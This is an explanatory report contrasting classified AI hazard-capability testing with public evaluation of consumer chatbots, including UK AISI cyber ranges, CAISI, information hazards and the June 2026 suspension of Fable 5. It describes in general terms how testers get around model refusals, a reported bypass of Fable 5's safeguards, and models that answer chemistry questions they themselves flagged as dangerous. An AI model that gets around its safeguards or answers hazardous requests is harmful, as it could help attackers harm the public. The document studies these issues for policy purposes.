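# Secret testing of dangerous AI capabilities and public evaluation of consumer AI products

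## Two kinds of AI testing and their different needs

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Governments, companies and private groups run these tests for many purposes, two of which call for opposite treatment of the results. Hazardous-capability testing measures whether a model could materially help someone cause mass harm through cyberattacks or through biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Consumer-facing evaluation measures how an AI product in public use behaves, such as how accurate or biased its answers are or whether it is safe for children. Governments often keep some or all of the results of hazard tests secret because the details could help an attacker. People who evaluate consumer products usually publish their results and name the companies, because the results protect hardly anyone if users never see them.

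### An example of each

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it suggested was too dangerous for public release, as Tom Quinn wrote on the technology site Digit. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested how well the model could attack computer systems and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

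Such challenges test single skills, but a real attack chains many together, so the institute had also built a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network for practising attacks. An attacker must complete 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The institute estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, and its average across all ten was 22. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16.

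The institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, because the test ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. Later results partly address this limitation. In December 2026, Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range to date. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy simulates a company network that has passed a security design review and has no deliberately planted way in.

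The consumer example comes from the 2026 American midterm elections. In November, the broadcaster NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots run for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. These questions have short answers that anyone can check, but registration deadlines, mail ballot procedures and polling locations vary across 50 states and thousands of local jurisdictions, according to *AI and Elections* by the nonprofit States United Democracy Center. A voter whose chatbot relies on last year's page, or another state's, can miss a deadline or go to the wrong polling place.

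### Five differences

Few people can act directly on the finding that a model can take over a corporate network. The developer can add safeguards or delay the release, and security agencies can prepare for attacks. Far more people run networks, but most of them only need to know that the model can do it. UK AISI ended its account of Mythos Preview by urging organisations to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs, none of which requires knowing how the model completed the 32 steps of the attack. A finding about how chatbots answer voting questions has a much larger audience. Roughly a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, according to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an evaluation of AI answers to election questions, and any of them might ask where to vote.

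The testers also need different access. For a hazard test, a government team usually depends on the developer's help. It wants the model before release, while a bad result can still change the developer's plans. It also wants a version with weakened safeguards, because a model that refuses to attack anything shows little about what it could do for someone who got around the refusals. Developers frequently supply such versions to CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. UK AISI also disabled the cyber safeguards on the models it ran on Zero Energy, and it cautions that the results do not reflect performance in public use, where the safeguards are on. Testers also need enough computing power. Mythos Preview's performance kept improving up to AISI's limit of 100 million tokens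 (the small chunks of text that a model processes), so a tester with a lower limit would have underestimated it.

A consumer tester, by contrast, wants the product exactly as the public gets it, with its filters and search tools in place. An ordinary account is often enough, and the company doesn't have to agree to the test or know about it. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* describes one such test at Columbia University's Tow Center, where researchers gave eight AI search products 200 news articles from twenty publishers.

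The two kinds of testing use material that differs in sensitivity. An answer key for questions about chemical weapons contains dangerous information, and a realistic attack exercise contains a working route into a network. The answers to voting questions are already public on the websites of state election offices, so any reader can check the grading. Both kinds of tester still have one reason to keep questions secret. Once a test's questions are in the text that models learn from, a high score may reflect memory rather than skill. Evaluators therefore keep a held-out test set, a group of questions that neither developers nor the public can see. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests for governments and businesses, makes this argument in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), saying that models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely, so governments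 need their own.

Criminals and hostile governments could learn from a hazard test which model to use for an attack or, if the write-up were careless, how to use it. Nobody could do comparable damage by learning that a chatbot gives the wrong registration deadline, but a company might correct only the published questions, or a campaign might quote one bad figure out of context.

A hazard report kept inside government is still useful because the developer and the security agencies can act on it. But the secrecy does real harm, since outside researchers cannot check the work and network operators may get no warning. A consumer evaluation loses nearly all of its value if it is not published, because users carry on trusting the product and the company faces no public pressure to fix it.

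Readers also lose the ability to compare results. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* reported that the evaluation firm Forum AI had found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections, far above the 14% in the test that NPR reported. Forum AI tested four chatbots rather than seven, and its election questions went beyond voting logistics. Both figures may well be right, but only someone who can see the questions and grading rules can tell.

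### Who does the testing

The central US body for hazard testing is a small center in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By 12 October 2026, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), it had a third name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is also the title of the NIST page that lists its duties. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. CAISI is a convenient short name for the center under all three names.

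The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. According to NIST, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Its budget is $10 million a year. The Associated Press reported that this was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and that the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

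A standards agency employs few people who can judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear device would help someone build one. So on 20 November 2024 the center set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce and became its chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the other founding members: two parts of the Pentagon (the National Security Agency and the office in charge of digital technology and AI), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency (CISA), and the National Institutes of Health, the health department's medical research arm.

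By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies. Their work ranges from nuclear, chemical and biological security to critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is one of the ten laboratories. In its announcement (PNNL, 2024), the psychologist Jessica Baweja described the work as evaluating models before deployment to determine what risks they might pose to the public.

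The agreements that CAISI announced in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow for testing in classified environments. The law restricts classified information to people who need it for their work and hold a security clearance, which is the government's formal permission to see material up to a given level of secrecy. The government normally grants a clearance after a background investigation. An engineer without one cannot read a classified report on a model that he or she helped to build. Even the threshold of cyber capability that makes a model a "covered frontier model" under Executive Order 14409 is classified. An agency can also withhold an unclassified report from the public to protect a company's trade secrets, or simply because it decides not to release it.

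The British institute was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, announced its present name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference. Its stated purpose also narrowed. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. In July 2026 the government announced that the institute would move from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose functions it was redistributing, to the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of the British government (Cabinet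 Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The move has since taken place (AISI, *AI Security Institute*).

Neither government has a comparable body for evaluating consumer AI products. Nonprofits do much of this evaluation. States United, for example, asked ChatGPT and Google AI common voter questions and reported that they connected voters with authoritative election information less than half the time. Firms such as Forum AI, broadcasters such as the BBC, and consumer groups such as the British association Which? also test chatbots. In contrast, the US government tests cars. The Associated Press story cites the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which runs cars into walls with dummies inside and publishes the crash data.

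### Cases that fit neither type neatly

Some chatbots sold to the public will also answer questions relevant to weapons. Scale AI and CAISI developed DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions about procedures that might yield either a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale ran about 30 leading models on it, and FedScoop reports that they were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at roughly 67%. The models often flagged a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. DualChem is a hazard test, but its finding that chatbots answer questions they have flagged also concerns product safety. Scale released the overall results but kept the test data private.

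Child safety can raise the same difficulty. In 2025, UK AISI set up a criminal misuse team that looks for ways to stop abusers from making child sexual abuse images with AI. Publishing which image generators are easy to abuse could help both parents and abusers.

The two institutes have also departed from this pattern in both directions. UK AISI published *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a study of whether people in Britain use AI to learn about politics and how doing so affects their knowledge, which is close to the subject of the test NPR reported. CAISI's duties include checking foreign AI systems for "malign foreign influence", which can mean examining the answers an ordinary user would get. In July 2026, the two institutes published a hazard test together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes the Chinese model's results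 on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack.

A government that wanted regular public testing of chatbots might first consider its existing AI testing institute, which has trained staff and working relations with developers. Those relations depend partly on discretion. Companies lend the institutes unreleased models with the safeguards off, and security agencies share what they know about weapons, on the understanding that much of what the testers learn will stay confidential. A consumer evaluator has to be willing to embarrass some of the same companies publicly, by name. It is unclear whether one institution can do both jobs and be believed both when it publishes and when it stays silent.

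## What harm publishing a hazard test can do

A hazard test produces many kinds of information besides a score, and some would do far more harm than others if published. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named the general problem, defined an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

Some of these hazards come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Others come from an idea alone. Once a government knows that a fission bomb is possible, for example, its scientists may be able to work out the details. Drawing attention to published facts can also be hazardous, because a person who wants to do harm has many options and benefits from learning which ones experts fear most. Bostrom calls these data, idea and attention hazards. An AI test can create all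 three. An answer key about weapons contains hazardous data, a report that a model took over a network reveals that this is possible, and a ranking of models by danger draws attention to the most dangerous ones.

Bostrom catalogued such harms but left open how common they are and whether the benefits of publishing outweigh them. He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, giving the example of Peter Wright's "rather dull" book *Spycatcher*, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

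### The parts of a hazard test

The answer key can be the most dangerous part of a biology or chemistry test. It may contain expert advice that an attacker could not easily find or check elsewhere. Because biological vulnerabilities can't be patched like software, that advice could stay useful for decades. The questions alone reveal less, but they show which obstacles the experts consider important. Publishing them would also end their use as a held-out test set.

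Testers also look for ways to draw out a model's full capability, which they call elicitation. They may give the model better tools, reword the task, get around its refusals or let it work for longer. Extra time can make a large difference, as it did with Mythos Preview. Lyptus Research measured hacking tasks by the time a person would need for them, and estimated how long a task various models could handle. For GPT-5.3 Codex, the estimate rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the model could use ten million tokens instead of two million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

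Anyone can buy more tokens, but a reliable way around a model's refusals is a discovery that other users could copy. If the model is closed, so that people can use it only through the developer's service, the developer can respond by changing the safeguards. It can't do that for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that users can remove such a model's safeguards and run copies that nobody monitors. A published method could therefore work on those copies indefinitely.

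A transcript records what the model wrote and did during the test, and in a cyber test that may be a worked example of an attack. The corporate network in The Last Ones is a simulation, so a transcript of Mythos Preview's 32 steps would not let anyone into a real company. But attackers could reuse individual techniques as long as real networks have similar weaknesses. In a biology test, a transcript might contain the same kind of advice as the answer key, mixed with the model's errors.

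A model tested on real software may find a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Criminals could exploit a published flaw until the maker writes a fix and users install it. Publishing the fix can also reveal the flaw. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 report on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

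Published scores could help criminals choose a model to misuse, or help spies choose one to steal. The scores become much less useful for this once better models appear.

The danger threshold is the level of capability above which a government or company treats a model as dangerous. A developer that knew the exact threshold could adjust a model to score just below it. A hostile government might learn from a published test some of what the testers do not know. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy says that classifying the cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. Hickok still criticizes the order, partly because many of the people who protect critical infrastructure will not know the results either.

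*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that drew on a conference of more than 100 people, favors more openness about thresholds. It says evaluators should keep test materials secure so that developers cannot game them, but suggests that even competitors may benefit from sharing carefully defined risk thresholds. These positions are easier to reconcile if a threshold has a general description as well as an exact pass mark. An adversary would learn very little from reading that a model is dangerous if it can take over a defended corporate network. They would learn more from the specific tasks and the required score, at least until the testers replaced them.

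Finally, testers may learn company secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to infer details of its size and design. Evaluators who work with several companies could also unintentionally carry knowledge between them. Competitors could use such secrets until the design went out of date, but this would mainly harm the company that lost them.

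Leaked weaknesses in the safeguards are different because criminals could use them against the public. Charnock and colleagues list these leaks alongside the damage to a company's reputation if worrying behavior became public. A confidentiality agreement may cover all of these harms, but only some of them are public safety reasons for secrecy, and a company's embarrassment at a bad result is not.

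### The special case of nuclear data

American law leaves private testers little freedom to decide what to publish about nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved control of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission and kept the Manhattan Project's strict controls on information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*. The 1954 Act still defines a category called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, this category covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exceptions are information the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category.

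Most classified information is secret because an official decided it should be. The Wikipedia article *Restricted Data* explains that some readers take the words "all data" in the 1954 Act to mean that nuclear information is "born classified", even if no government agency created it. On that reading, a private company could create Restricted Data by writing realistic questions about weapon design, even if its staff had never seen a classified document. A model's correct answers might also count as Restricted Data.

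The Act does not cover germs, chemicals or computer code. People who build tests in those fields must obey other laws, such as export controls, but they make many release decisions themselves.

### How builders of biology tests have handled release

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, is an attempt to publish as much as possible. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released 4,157 multiple-choice questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. They argued that private tests were holding back research, particularly because other scientists needed a public test to develop "unlearning", the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model after training.

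To make publication safe, the team asked about prerequisites for the most dangerous knowledge, closely related subjects, or single components of that knowledge, rather than asking about it directly. The team dropped any question an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers helped review the whole set for compliance with US export controls.

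Li and colleagues removed 122 sensitive biology questions and kept them private, which let them test whether the public questions were an adequate substitute. Two open-weight models got similar proportions of the public and private questions right, and after unlearning, their scores on both sets fell together. This is good evidence that a harmless question can substitute for a harmful one, but it comes from two models that are now old and from a test of knowledge alone. Li and colleagues caution that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps needed to make a weapon. A test of whether a model can carry out those steps would be harder to replace with safe questions.

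SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, has been more restrictive with a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 542 prompts. Models should refuse 398 of them when they come from ordinary users and answer the other 144. SecureBio offers the prompts on request to organizations with a record in AI safety research. It also holds back some prompts to detect whether models have been trained on the rest. It publishes the results on a public tracker.

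Of 52 models, the most cautious refused over 96% of the prompts that models should refuse, while the most permissive refused about 6%. Marshall and colleagues warn of "model shopping", in which a malicious user looks for the most capable model that will answer a given question. Their own tracker could help such a user find models that will answer. Judging which models are most capable depends on tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which some of the same researchers built in 2025. It measures how well models can help troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses, compared with human experts.

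Marshall and colleagues hope the tracker will press developers to improve. After Google changed its safeguards, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 45.5% to 73.5% on prompts it should refuse, with little effect on its answers to harmless questions. So developers can fix this kind of problem quickly once they decide to, but the Gemini result doesn't show whether a public ranking makes them decide to.

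Other recent tests have published different amounts of their material. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) published two of its 107 evaluations as examples and restricted access to the full set. *BioDisclose* (2026) released its scoring guide, code and overall results, along with descriptions of its 24 scenarios that replace the sensitive details with placeholders.

In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do practical biology tasks and found that every agent outperformed the median human expert on all three tasks. They left out one sensitive prompt but published the finding because they judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. Publishing it creates an attention hazard, but also lets governments and the companies that sell laboratory materials know that they can no longer rely on a shortage of skilled people for protection.

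### When to publish: an illustration

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why the parts of a test need different treatment. Suppose that publishing a part brings a benefit *b* each month for its useful life of *T* months, and does harm *h* each month until the information in it becomes common anyway, after *L* months.

Publishing now is worth *bT* − *hL*, and waiting until the information is common is worth *b*(*T* − *L*). Suppose *b* = 2, *h* = 5, *T* = 12 and *L* = 6.5, which might describe an attack method. Publishing now gives 24 − 32.5 = −8.5, waiting gives 2 × 5.5 = 11, and never publishing gives 0. A bare score would do much less harm, so suppose its *h* is 0.5 and the other values are the same.

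| | Attack method (*h* = 5) | Bare score (*h* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | −8.5 | 20.75 |
| Wait 6.5 months | 11 | 11 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 |

It is best to delay publishing the attack method but publish the score at once. In this model, each month of early publication adds *b* in benefit and *h* in harm, so delay makes sense only if *h* is larger than *b*. The length of the delay doesn't change that comparison, but it does change how much the public loses. Here, the public would lose 13 units of benefit if a harmless result were needlessly delayed.

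The value of 6.5 months comes from an estimate of how soon dangerous capabilities spread. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index, scored about as well on cyber capabilities as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. After that long, people who could not get the original model, or could not get around its safeguards, can download an open-weight model with similar capabilities.

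Other estimates differ somewhat. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight model it tested was four months behind on short cyber tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated networks. It had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. Lyptus Research put the gap at about 5.7 months. With *L* = 4, publishing the attack method now would be worth 4 and waiting would be worth 16. With *L* = 10, publishing now would be worth −26 and waiting would be worth 4. Waiting is better in both cases, but publishing now is mildly useful with the shorter gap and very harmful with the longer one.

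A larger problem is that Epoch AI measured the spread of a capability, whereas *L* refers to the spread of a piece of information. The makers of a program may fix a software flaw within weeks, long before any open-weight model could have found it. But a way around a model's refusals might do little harm while the only capable models are closed, since their developers can block it, and far more once an open-weight model with similar defenses is as capable. Much of the harm would then begin at month *L*, although the calculation includes no harm after that month.

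The estimate also applies only to cyber capabilities. AISI warns against using its tests to draw conclusions about other capabilities, and knowledge about weapons may stay rare for many years. If *L* is longer than *T*, waiting until the information is common is the same as never publishing it.

The benefit of publishing is unlikely to be constant either. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as "preparation time", when defenders can use the best closed models to strengthen their systems before attackers get comparable models without the safeguards. A warning is most valuable at the start of that period. An institute that withheld its whole report until open-weight models caught up would warn people just as the danger arrived, so it should usually publish the general finding well before the method.

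### Do scores help attackers?

The case for secrecy is strongest for answer keys, attack methods and unpatched flaws, and much weaker for scores and general descriptions of how a test works. Learning that an institute counts completed steps on a simulated network does not enable anyone to break into a hospital's. Attackers can also try out public models themselves at little cost. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

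Developers often publish such scores anyway. In August 2026, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026), the company was then limiting access to selected security partners. A government would have protected nothing by keeping the same model's score secret, because Z.ai had published it.

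Defenders of secrecy can argue that a trustworthy comparison is more useful to an attacker than a company's advertising. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 and concluded that it probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release. A criminal who wanted to avoid monitoring could choose the model on that basis. A foreign intelligence service might use scores for closed models to decide which company's model to steal.

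This reply is not very convincing for GLM-5.2, because anyone could download the model and compare it with its few serious rivals. It is more persuasive for an unreleased model that outsiders cannot try, unless the developer has already advertised the model's abilities, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

This argument may also be more persuasive in biology than in hacking. A hacker finds out quickly whether an attack worked, but an amateur who asks a model about a pathogen may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. With scores from expert graders, the amateur would know which model to trust. Breaking the scores down by topic increases the danger. Marshall and colleagues found one theme on which almost all of the 52 models had weak safeguards. The developers need to know which theme it was, but until they have strengthened those safeguards, the same information would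 help anyone looking for a model that will answer.

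## How a classified test runs and what follows from it

The US government shares the detailed results of a hazard test almost only with the developer and the security agencies. This secrecy is easiest to defend when the government and the developer have time to agree on what the developer may see, and much harder to defend when the government acts against a company on unpublished evidence, as it did in June 2026.

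### From agreement to decision

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divided hazard testing between agencies that already handled secrets and a civilian body that worked with companies, the AI Safety Institute (later renamed CAISI). It gave the institute 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their public release. The tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and malicious behavior by models acting on their own.

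Other agencies handled the classified tests. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, had 120 days to develop tests of cyber capabilities. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, also had 120 days to develop tests of nuclear and radiological risks. Classified tests of biological and chemical risks were further behind. Officials had 210 days just to write a plan for them, and had to consider how to stop anyone from mistaking a realistic test for weapons development.

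A test begins with a voluntary agreement. Earlier agreements gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and three more companies signed in May 2026. The company then hands over the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Officials cannot type classified questions into an ordinary chatbot, so the 2024 memorandum also called for legal and technical ways to move companies' models securely into government facilities.

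Staff with clearances then run the tests. The NNSA's tests were to combine automated questions with red-teaming, in which people try to draw dangerous answers out of the model. Its staff could use Restricted Data and classified intelligence about threats. They would test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (extra training) that might make it more capable. They had to finish a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving the model.

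Agencies had another 30 days to share their results with the institute, as far as classification allowed. If a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer and recommend what to do. Today the TRAINS Taskforce also gives CAISI regular feedback from experts across the government.

The developer made the final decision in this design. The institute could recommend stronger safeguards or a delay, but it had no power of its own to block a release.

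### A filter for secrets the company could not see

The nuclear work shows how a company can act on a classified test without seeing all of it. In April 2024, months before Biden's memorandum, Anthropic and the NNSA began assessing whether the company's Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. NNSA staff red-teamed the models in a secure environment for a year. They then drew up a list of "nuclear risk indicators" to distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic.

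Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an automated system that labels conversations as harmful or harmless. It had to keep its users' conversations confidential and could not show them to the government, so it took example prompts from the NNSA and generated artificial ones (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the process.

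In preliminary tests, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

Those three figures also show the rough mix of prompts in the test. All the errors were harmful prompts that the classifier missed, and these made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) must have been harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless prompts would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of those 80. Almost all real conversations are harmless, so even a much lower rate could produce more false alarms than correct flags.

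Once Anthropic began using the classifier on a share of real conversations, it wrongly flagged some that were only about events in the Middle East. A second system, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately dangerous prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

The partnership is good evidence that secrecy need not prevent a repair. But Anthropic could not tell whether the list was complete. If the NNSA had left out a topic because naming it would reveal a secret, the classifier might miss conversations about that topic. The test might not expose the gap either, because the artificial prompts were also based on examples that the NNSA had chosen to share, so only people who knew the secret could notice it.

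### The NSA takes charge of cyber thresholds

President Trump rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, but the civilian institute continued under its new name. In June 2025 its job was still to lead unclassified evaluations. The May 2026 agreements weakened the old division between unclassified and classified testing, because they support testing in classified environments and allow evaluators from across the government to take part.

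Within days, the page with details of the tests under those agreements had disappeared from the government's website, according to a Reuters report in ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The link later led to CAISI's general website. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and setting the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA would lead this work, consulting NIST and several White House officials. The NSA Director would then consult the head of CISA and others before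 deciding which models had crossed the threshold. The order does not require the Director to consult NIST or the Commerce Department on that decision.

The other was a voluntary framework for dealing with developers. A developer could ask whether a model under development would count as covered. If so, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the government would help choose and which were meant to include operators of critical infrastructure. This period comes before the release to partners, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. A developer that let its partners use a model for several weeks before the public would therefore have to involve the government earlier than those reports suggest.

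Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing a model. This limits how officials may read Section 3 but not the government's powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the release date several times and met no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

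On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning. One official said the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat.

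At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order. Export controls let the Commerce Department require a license before foreigners, including those in the United States, get access to sensitive technology. The order covered every foreign national, including those who worked at Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

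Anthropic published its objections the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the letter did not specify the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The technique in the report was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any trick.

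Anthropic later tested this comparison more fully and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic listed, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents.

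In public, officials criticized Anthropic's attitude more than they disputed its technical claims. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and should have fixed the problem or paused access. This criticism has some merit. Amazon got past the safeguards within about two days of the launch, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a much broader way around them, so a minor bypass might have been an early sign of a serious one.

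At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). In the exchanges S&P Global reported, he did not describe any test of Amazon's technique. If CAISI checked the technique before the order, its staff had less than a day to do so. Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required. The bureau had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a license.

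The public evidence favors Anthropic on the narrow question of whether the technique gave access to an unusual capability. Anthropic's testing is far from neutral, but the company named the models it had compared, and Moussouris had read the report. Amrith Ramkumar of *The Wall Street Journal* said in a PBS interview, reported by Sy and Hudgins, that many cybersecurity experts who had seen the report also called the order an overreaction. But he added that officials had released few specifics. Outsiders could not tell whether the officials had other evidence.

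Outsiders also could not rule out a political motive, because the government kept its technical reasons secret. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in February after the company refused to provide a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. No public evidence shows that this dispute influenced the order.

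On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick for the missing explanation. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they requested the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of the people or bodies who took part in them. They also asked whether the department had held all models to the same standard and who would decide when access could return.

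On 26 June the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its tests.

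According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment applied to the old safeguards too, it is unclear why the government needed to take the model away from everyone. CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments by then, so the public learned its conclusion from Anthropic, whose safeguards it had tested.

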